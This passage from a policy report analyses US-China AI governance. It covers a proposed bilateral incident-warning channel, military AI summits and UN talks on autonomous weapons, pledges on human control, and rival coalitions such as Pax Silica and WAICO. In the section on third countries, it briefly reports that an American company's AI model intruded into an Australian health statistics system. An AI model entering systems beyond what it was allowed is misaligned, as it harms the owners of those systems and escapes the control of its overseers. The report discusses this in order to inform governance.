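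Supporters of a separate, narrow safety track point out that both countries benefit from a warning about a runaway agent, so neither needs a concession in return for sending one. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly the same danger, because neither could then gain by withholding participation. The September agreement supports this view, since the two sides reached it without negotiating over chips. According to Huxiu, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies that month of copying American models by training on their output, and China still came to the talks.

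However, a narrow track may never get beyond measures that demand little of either side. Sending a warning takes almost no effort, but holding back a frontier model could lose a company its position in the market, and a government that asks for such a sacrifice will probably have to offer something in return. It would also want proof that the other side was keeping its word, and a commentary on the Geneva talks in China-US Focus had already described the lack of such proof as the weakness of parallel promises. It therefore makes sense to keep the incident channel separate from chips and to leave open a larger bargain on limits for frontier models, once each side can check what the other is doing.

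Even the incident channel is not fully separate from trade talks at present. The same two men handle AI and tariffs, and in September they also discussed a trade truce due to expire on November 10. A new trade dispute could end the AI dialogue even if no one objected to its contents.

### Effects on the wider talks

On September 28 a foreign reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether the new dialogue meant that China had changed its position. The reporter said that China had favored broad, multilateral governance while the United States wanted a limited arrangement on safety and alerts, and that the agreement looked closer to the American position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not accept this. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), he repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was also willing to talk with the United States. Xinhua reported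 that he called the bilateral talks an important way to spread AI's benefits and part of building a stable relationship.

A commentary from Tsinghua University says that China has not publicly set out clear aims for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. Nearly everything known about the planned work on testing and alerts comes from Bessent. None of that work concerns training or computing power for poorer countries, or fair representation, which are the subjects China emphasizes at the UN.

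China and the United States discuss frontier safety between themselves, leaving the subject of development to everyone else. This could leave the UN process with little of substance to decide, since other governments would have no say in what counts as a dangerous model. But the bilateral talks did not cause this division. A year before they began, Chinese diplomats were already saying little about frontier safety at the UN, and the United States had rejected global governance of AI. Without the talks, the two governments would probably not have discussed frontier safety with each other at all.

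Bilateral work could also help multilateral governance. Some of the experts convened by Tanner and colleagues wanted the two powers to begin with specific cooperation, and an incident channel would be one example. Karson and Koh would start the channel with two countries to keep it simple and leave room for others to join. They suggest basing the incident notice on existing models, including an OECD reporting framework, which other governments could adopt without waiting for an invitation. Cai makes openness a condition of cooperation, arguing that global governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers.

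The intrusion into Australia's health statistics service shows why third countries have an interest in the talks. An American company's model entered an Australian system, and Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between the United States and China. If the two governments publish their definition of an incident and their notification form, Australia and others can use them in their own arrangements with either country. If they keep both secret, other countries will still depend on what the developers choose to tell them.

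## Military AI

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, recommend targets and steer drones. Governments mostly discuss these uses separately from civilian AI, partly because the General Assembly left them out of the UN Dialogue's mandate. China attends the main meetings on military AI but has endorsed only one of the three summit declarations on the subject, while the United States has endorsed two. China endorsed the main declaration at three of the four civilian AI summits.

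### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023*, about 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the first summit, including 80 government representatives. China and the United States both endorsed the resulting Call to Action. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that the United States presented its own framework, while China recommended pursuing further work through the UN.

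At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 61 of the 96 countries present, including the United States, supported a more detailed Blueprint for Action. About 30 countries, including China, India and Israel, did not sign, and Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

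China did not explain its refusal. Ma Shengkun, the arms control official who led its delegation, asked the major powers to be prudent and prevent an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). When reporters pressed the Foreign Ministry, its spokeswoman pointed to Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance. The Asia Pacific Foundation suggests that Beijing wanted to keep its army free to adopt AI quickly, and that it prefers UN frameworks to ones it sees as Western.

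The Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons may also have been an obstacle. It calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", as reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024). The word "informing" extends this beyond the launch order and could cover software used to determine whether a radar signal is an incoming missile. The White House had already disclosed that China refused to make a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted.

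At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration, "Pathways to Action". Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed it on the closing day. *A Coruña Declaration*, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45.

| Summit | States taking part | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 government representatives | 57; press reports say more than 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
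| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Declined | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | Declined | Declined |

The A Coruña text contains 20 principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that governments affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, robust testing and the sharing of information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) explains that the states left out proposals from an expert commission, which grew out of the first summit, for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. Fear of a nuclear commitment therefore cannot explain why China declined to endorse the text this time.

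### Reasons for declining at A Coruña

China's official account of the summit gives no reason for not signing the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the account at length. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said weapons must always remain under human control and countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He wanted rules based on broad consensus, with the UN playing its role. According to the same account, China will continue "military intelligentization", its term for building AI into its armed forces, without entering an arms race.

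Jin Liang, writing in Beijing Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper in the capital, was more specific. He argued that China objected to vague phrases such as "responsible use" and to the lack of anything to offset the lead of countries that started early. He also wrote that China is catching up in military AI and wants room to develop and deploy it. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because if the principles are too vague to have any effect, as Jin also suggests, they would hardly hold back the Chinese army. The more plausible concern is that other governments would later interpret the vague words to suit themselves.

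Jin attributes the American refusal to a wish to protect a technological lead, keep US intentions ambiguous and write rules only with allies. This account comes from a competitor, but it fits Washington's open preference for like-minded partners over global bodies. The change of administration also matters, because Joe Biden's government endorsed the first two texts.

Other governments had their own reasons to hesitate. A Reuters report in Dawn cites delegates who blamed uncertainty over relations between the United States and Europe. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, described a prisoner's dilemma. Every government might be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to keep them.

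### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, as the UN uses the term, identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so China can block any rule it opposes.

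China said in 2018 that it favored a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A position paper it submitted that April shows how little the ban would cover. China described the weapons in question by five features:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
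- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would exclude almost every system that armies are now building. To fall under the ban, a weapon must, among other things, kill indiscriminately and be impossible to recall. A drone that chooses its own targets would be excluded if an operator could recall it. Few commanders would want a weapon that meets the definition, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that kill indiscriminately. In a 2022 paper, China used the same features to define "unacceptable" systems and called weapons that remain under human control "acceptable", however autonomous they are.

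China's votes in the General Assembly have been similarly cautious. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted in favor and China abstained. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a broader resolution on military AI, based on ideas from the REAIM summits, and only Russia and North Korea opposed it. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state, including China and the United States, either voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons.

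A group of government experts in the CCW spent three years on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair revised after each session. By September 2026, more than 70 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus, so China must at least have been willing not to block the text.

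The parties met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a binding protocol within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account of what followed. China was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. Russia led the objections, and diplomats accused it of stalling. American delegates looked for a compromise but resisted a binding treaty.

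China's reported "willingness" is weak evidence that its policy has changed. The Guardian also describes European and NATO states as willing, yet it names Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted a new binding law. China could also welcome a protocol without changing its policy if the protocol banned only weapons with the five features China has set out. Still, China did not join Russia in blocking the talks, and it appeared more open to a treaty than the United States did.

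In a compromise on November 21, the parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument but postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The General Assembly, which needs only a majority to adopt resolutions, is much less divided. In October, 163 states voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, though General Assembly resolutions are not binding.

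### Two statements on human control

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint. According to both governments' written accounts, the two presidents affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge is narrower than the Blueprint's wording because it covers the decision but not the systems that inform it, so a president could keep the pledge and still order a launch because of an AI system's false missile warning.

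On November 20, 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from either government mentions the agreement, and Bessent's descriptions of it, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), vary. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

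A rule for "any" decision would cover a single drone choosing a single truck, while a rule for only major operations might still allow that drone to fire on its own. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who switches on a system in the morning has been involved in whatever it does that afternoon.

Some evidence supports Bessent's account. American delegates in Geneva said that week that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting says that AI must stay under human control but does not mention the military. The subject therefore probably came up without either president objecting to the principle. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

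### The difficulty of verification

Older arms control agreements mostly limit things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos, which they can visit and see in satellite photographs. Human control of a weapon isn't visible in this way. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval before attacking, and the drone looks the same from outside either way.

Letting foreign inspectors examine the software would solve only part of the problem. Armies are unlikely to agree, because the inspectors would learn how the system recognizes targets and perhaps how to deceive it. Even if an army did agree, the inspectors could vouch only for the version they had seen, and the army could install another after they left. Records of who approved each attack would help, but the army that keeps them could alter them. A violation might be discovered only after an attack,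 when the other side would have to guess whether a person or a machine had ordered it.

Real human control is also hard to identify. Bot Mutiny cites a figure from the Guardian, drawn from investigative reports, that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a single officer would have 3.6 seconds per decision. A hundred officers working in parallel would have six minutes per decision, which may or may not be enough to check a target, depending on what they can see. In both cases a person formally approves every strike, and an outsider could not easily tell the two apart.

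The nuclear pledge is easier to believe than the understanding on military decisions, though nobody can verify either. No president has much to gain by giving up the power to start a nuclear war, and China's Communist Party, which insists on commanding the army, has particular reason to keep it. Automating conventional weapons, however, gives one side an advantage in speed, which grows if the other side waits for human approval. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua expert dialogue for seven years, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. An unverified promise can last in the same way, but only if keeping it serves both sides.

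### China's conduct on military and civilian AI

China often says that it bases its choices on the forum, because it wants the UN to lead and objects to Western clubs. This explains only part of its record on military AI. China signed the Call to Action in The Hague, at a meeting that two American allies had organized, but later withheld its support from UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear risks. American absence does not explain China's decision not to sign in Seoul either, because the United States signed there.

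Whether China endorses a text depends more on how specific the text is than on whether it covers military or civilian AI. China endorsed general principles at Bletchley Park, The Hague, Paris and New Delhi. It declined the two more detailed military texts and the civilian ministers' statement in Seoul, in which governments planned to define unacceptable risks. On this evidence, China treats military and civilian AI more alike than the number of its signatures suggests, and the numbers differ because REAIM's texts became more detailed while those of the civilian summits became less so. In A Coruña, the signatories declared themselves convinced that it was time to put the earlier principles into practice (REAIM, 2026).

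A commitment on military AI restricts the state's own forces. When Chinese diplomats accept language on safe AI at a civilian summit, any burden would fall mainly on companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, and regulators can decide later how much to require of them. A rule on autonomous weapons would limit what the People's Liberation Army can buy and use against an American force that accepts no such limit. Chinese officials ask for human control in both fields, but they define weapons that lack it so narrowly that the demand would barely restrict their army. The experts' draft is due by the end of 2028. Accepting a binding ban that also covered weapons an operator can still switch off would be a real concession by China.

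## How other states align, hedge and form coalitions

Most governments have no frontier AI developer and depend on other countries for models, chips or both. They can join bodies led by China, bodies led by the United States, or both, and they can make arrangements with one another. Many do more than one, because the coalitions cover different subjects and place few duties on their members.

### Members, subjects and obligations

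| Coalition or text | Members | Subject | Obligations | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026, 25 by August | Supply chains for minerals, energy, chips and AI | Non-binding declaration | Outside |
| AI Opportunity Statement | The United States and 34 others | Pro-growth AI policy | Political statement | Outside |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 Pax Silica countries | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure | Five working groups, no treaty duties | Outside |
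| Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) declaration on AI | 9 states | Infrastructure, training, investment and standards | Political, partly voluntary | Signed |
| G7 | 7 states | Developers' reports on risk, children's safety | Voluntary | Outside |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 20 states and the EU have signed | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding once in force | Has not signed |
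| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if Britain succeeds | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Not yet agreed | In the G20 |

Pax Silica is the main American coalition. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders from December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Ten more signed in Washington in June, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg of the State Department called it an economic security coalition. Security here mostly means control of mines, chip factories and data centers, and has little to do with how AI models behave.

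The coalition has modest funds so far. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department plans three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money will pay for a system that verifies where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, several experts asked what Pax Silica offered its members, since it had no public roadmap.

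Two further texts go beyond supply chains. Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is the closest the American coalition has come to a position on AI safety, and it opposes binding rules. The San Francisco Declaration followed on November 15, 2026. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that its signatories agreed on shared definitions of what to protect, including software and know-how whose transfer could create military or intelligence risks. They did not agree on any tariffs or trade bans. China's response was still hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the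 group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

One of China's own groupings is the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic group that also includes Russia, India and most of Central Asia. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates the declaration on AI that SCO leaders adopted in Tianjin on September 1, 2025. The leaders supported a central role for the UN, welcomed China's resolution on capacity-building, and planned to finance AI projects through the group's network of banks. On safety, they promised to develop "safe and responsible AI" and to balance development with security, but proposed no tests or limits. All nine states that issued the declaration have since joined WAICO. India, the SCO's tenth member, is not listed among the states that issued the declaration or those that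 joined WAICO.

BRICS, a looser group of large emerging economies, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that also gave the UN the central role. Its members have since joined different groups. Seven of the eleven (Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Iran and Indonesia) are in WAICO, while India and the United Arab Emirates have joined Pax Silica instead. The total of eleven includes Saudi Arabia, whose membership is ambiguous.

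The G7's main work on AI safety is the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Participating developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026 and have encouraged developers to use the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the nine declarations the leaders adopted at the Évian summit a month later referred to the process. China is not a G7 member, but it could still use the OECD's categories in notices on the US-China incident channel.

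The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to take effect. Governments must address the risks that private companies create but may choose how. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The United States signed on the first day, under Joe Biden, and is still listed as a signatory. China took no part in the drafting and could join only by invitation once the treaty is in force.

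### Kazakhstan between Washington and Shanghai

Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica on June 25, 2026, and to WAICO, the Chinese body, three weeks later, but its interest in WAICO came first. Xinhua Silk Road reported in September 2025 that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev wanted Kazakhstan to support China's proposal and help prepare it. In Shanghai he said that "no country should remain only a consumer" of AI, according to his press office, Akorda. He also asked WAICO's members for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, which its sponsors had left out of their priorities, The Times of Central Asia reported.

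Kazakhstan's reasons for joining the American group are more commercial. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents membership as a route to data centers and high-tech manufacturing. Kazakhstan can offer uranium in return. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactors received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Kazakhstan also borders China, one of its largest trading partners. Kazakh diplomats call the policy of keeping ties with both powers "multi-vector", and it has worked for years in energy and mining.

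On August 14 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they might have to choose between competing AI alliances. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," but according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*, it would bar Pax Silica members only from rival initiatives whose requirements conflict with the American framework. China's embassy in Washington told the United States to stop sowing discord by making countries choose sides.

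Such a conflict is hard to find in what Kazakhstan has signed. The Pax Silica declaration sets out expectations about screening investment and protecting sensitive technology. According to The Times of Central Asia, the Kazakh government's summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to computing, procurement or controlled technology. A uranium contract with an American utility does not interfere with a training course in Shanghai, but employing Chinese engineers at a data center with American chips might create a conflict, which Washington could address by setting conditions on the project. Helberg seemed to have this in mind in January, when he distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing in response to a question about Kazakhstan and similar countries.

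The American objection is therefore mostly about trust. An unnamed US official told Reuters that it is difficult to call a country a reliable partner if it joins both WAICO and Pax Silica. Washington may also want to deny WAICO the respectability that a Pax Silica member brings. But the threat also carries risks for the United States, which wants Kazakhstan's minerals. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, thinks Astana did not expect a red line and that pressure could easily backfire. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, says in The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) that Kazakhstan is probably closer to the Chinese approach because it wants open technology without political conditions.

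Tokayev has not backed away from Shanghai. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official, Paul Kapur, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about the two memberships. Around the same time, Tokayev told Xinhua that Kazakhstan's approach to AI was in line with China's. The letter was still unsent in early September. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did the EU, Germany or the Netherlands, so its absence was not necessarily a penalty.

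### Other states on several lists

Kazakhstan was the only state known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO in September 2026. Overlapping memberships between the other bodies have caused much less trouble.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | Council of Europe convention | Network of AI safety institutes | G7 summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Georgia | Yes | No | Signed | No | No |
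| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partner |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | Partner |
| India | No | Yes | No | No | Partner |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | Yes | Signed | Yes | Member |
| European Union | No | Yes | Ratified | Yes | Took part |

Georgia is the only country to have signed both the Council of Europe convention, on its opening day in September 2024, and the WAICO agreement, nearly two years later. The convention holds every party to the same human rights standards, while WAICO's members commit to respecting "civilizational diversity". Georgia has little to reconcile in practice yet, because it has not ratified the convention and WAICO has no rules that would contradict it. Serbia, another Council of Europe member, joined WAICO without signing the convention.

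Kenya's position is the most useful for safety because it is the only country publicly listed as a member of both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes, which has kept China out. Kenya was also a guest of the G7 a month before it helped found WAICO. Kenyan officials could take the network's methods for testing models to a WAICO working group. Whether they do depends on how many trained testers Kenya can spare and whether WAICO's other members want the help.

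American officials seem to tolerate a partner's work at the UN much more readily than its membership of a Chinese organization. El Salvador joined Pax Silica at a summit in late June 2026, and less than two weeks later its UN ambassador was co-chairing the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which the United States had called an overreach. Costa Rica, which had led the negotiations that created the Dialogue, joined Pax Silica at the same summit.

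### India, Brazil and the European Union

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on February 20, 2026, the day Michael Kratsios addressed India's AI summit in New Delhi. That same week, India was securing China's endorsement of the summit's own declaration. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treats the signing as part of repairing relations with Washington after a turbulent year. India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, so it has moved closer to the United States on technology than its membership in BRICS and the SCO would suggest.

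Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, gives two reasons for India's absence from the Chinese organization. The first is distrust, which deepened after Pakistan, now a WAICO member, relied on Chinese weapons in its last armed clash with India. The second is that India looks to European regulation as a model. The first reason is more convincing, because India's own summit produced a text favoring voluntary, industry-led measures, and a government that wanted rules like Europe's would probably not have accepted that.

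Brazil, by contrast, joined WAICO but has kept its other contacts. It attended the G7 summit as a partner, and in Geneva it asked for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, while China expressed only openness to one. Hárs attributes Brazil's WAICO membership to its place in BRICS, but that can be only part of the reason, because India and the United Arab Emirates are also in BRICS and did not join. A country that wants more say in AI governance also has something to gain from being a founding member of an organization whose rules are still unwritten.

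The EU comes closest to having a position of its own. It has joined Pax Silica, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". That claim is debatable. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, which should give Europe some bargaining power, but the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe wastes part of it because it lacks a coherent chip policy.

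The EU relies on law for AI safety. Any company that offers an AI system there must follow the AI Act, wherever it is based, so the EU can influence Chinese developers without China's agreement or a seat in WAICO. At the UN Dialogue, EU representative Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom, but the EU has postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which makes the warning less persuasive. Hárs thinks European regulation and WAICO are unlikely to be compatible. For now the obstacle is political, because WAICO has no rules on model testing that could conflict with the EU's.

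### Singapore and Britain as go-betweens

Singapore keeps scientific contact separate from its choice of partners in trade and security. It helped found Pax Silica and belongs to the network of safety institutes. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists it among the ten signatories in November. Singapore has not joined WAICO, but in April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. This role is fairly safe for a small state because a list of research priorities requires no concessions from the United States or China, but for the same reason it does not bring a government agreement much closer.

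Britain has a larger aim. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026, that he wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and the leaders will meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28 of that year. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
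- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's immediate concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. He has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is seeking an international agreement before legislating at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

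The G20 includes both China and the United States, which makes it a better place to agree on frontier safety than the G7 or Pax Silica, neither of which includes China. It also works by consensus. The Prime Minister's Office does not mention China in its announcement, but *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Burnham had presented Britain as an honest broker. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), relaying an interview in The Economist, reports that he admitted it would not be easy to find controls that China and the United States both accept.

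The first guardrail should be the easiest to agree on, because Xi has called for human control of AI in almost the same terms. The second and third would change how companies behave. That is harder for China, where few developers publish safety results, and for the Trump administration, which prefers voluntary arrangements. A compact limited to the first guardrail could probably get everyone in Manchester to sign, but it would add little to what governments accepted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain will achieve more if China and the United States accept some form of independent checks, even voluntary ones.

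China has some grounds to doubt Britain as a broker. Britain excluded Chinese officials from the testing plan at Bletchley, coordinates a network of safety institutes that China is not in, and signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before Burnham's speech. But Britain's institute has examined both Chinese and American models, and few governments can match its technical knowledge. Opening part of the work on standards to Chinese testers would be the most direct way for Britain to show that it wants China's role to be more than ceremonial.

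### Why governments choose as they do

Access to models is one of the stronger motives for alignment. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want assurances of continued access to American frontier models. They became nervous after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If Washington can delay an American company's product, customers in Berlin or New Delhi can lose access to it too. Membership seems to offer some protection against that, although the declaration is non-binding and gives signatories no right to any model. Countries that rely on Chinese developers have a similar worry, since Beijing spent much of 2026 considering limits on foreign access.

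Cost matters more to companies than to diplomats. According to the same discussion, several firms have turned to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or afford, and others use both. A government can therefore align with Washington while its businesses run on Chinese open-weight models. This weakens any demand that a country choose one side, because the State Department can write to a foreign ministry but has no similar influence over a start-up that has already downloaded the weights.

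There is little evidence that debt to China led countries to join WAICO. Hárs argues that Ethiopia and Kenya, which owe China for large infrastructure projects, had "little choice" but to join. He gives no figures, and the membership list does not fit the argument well. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and has not joined. Kenya also works with the G7 and the Western safety institutes, which suggests it has other options. Debt may make a government more willing to do China a small favor, such as signing an agreement with few duties. Only a larger request, such as giving up an American contract, would show how much leverage China has.

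Distrust of China explains why some states have stayed out of WAICO better than debt explains why others have joined. The Philippines, which disputes parts of the South China Sea with China, has not joined, and neither has India. Thailand has not joined either, which is harder to explain because its relations with Beijing are very good. Distrust of the United States also plays a part. Karazhanov complains that Washington uses technology as a political lever, and the draft letter will not have changed his mind.

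Aligning with the United States can also be unpopular at home. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a technology hub planned under Pax Silica for a site about the size of 3,000 football fields. China's offers of training places and downloadable models need no land, so local opponents have less to protest against. A Chinese-built data center of the same size might well draw protests just as large.

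## What China's participation has changed in global AI governance

WAICO's membership list is weak evidence of how much China has changed global AI governance, because Kazakhstan, Kenya and Brazil each joined for reasons of their own. To credit China with an effect, we would need to know what governments would have done had it stayed away. Nobody can observe that, but the order of events, the wording of texts and the results of meetings without China offer some clues. During the same period, the United States turned against global AI governance in 2025, and host governments steered summits toward their own economic aims. Either could have produced changes that look like China's work.

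| Possible effect | Evidence that China caused it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda: development gains on safety | Forums take up Chinese proposals that few others were making | Hosts wanted investment, and developing countries wanted access |
| Membership: more states have a seat | States with no place before now take part and influence decisions | The UN opened its own forum to everyone |
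| Commitments: someone must do something new | A government or developer accepts a duty because China is involved | American opposition keeps texts voluntary, and alarm about new models drives the rest |
| Structure: several systems instead of one | States move work, money or staff from older bodies to Chinese ones | Western clubs had already divided the field |

### The agenda

China has most clearly shaped the agenda in the forums it runs. The 2026 APEC meetings on AI and WAICO's planned work both give training, open models and adoption much higher priority than frontier safety. Elsewhere its influence is hard to find. At the UN, China pressed for capacity-building, but so did many other developing countries.

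Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how far China's agenda differs from others. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They coded fifteen AI governance texts and bodies by how strongly each emphasizes a set of principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined the scores in one index:

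orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO's plans as of June 2026 scored +2, the EU's AI Act scored −2, and the UN Dialogue and panel together scored 0. On a separate scale for development, none of the eight Western-led bodies scored high, while six of the other seven did, including the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. China is not a member of the African Union, so the demand for a development-first agenda does not depend on Beijing.

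The index subtracts safety from development, so a body that emphasizes both scores near zero, as does one that emphasizes neither. The opposition that appears between safety and development is therefore built into the formula. China's 2025 action plan lists safety and controllability among its principles, alongside development.

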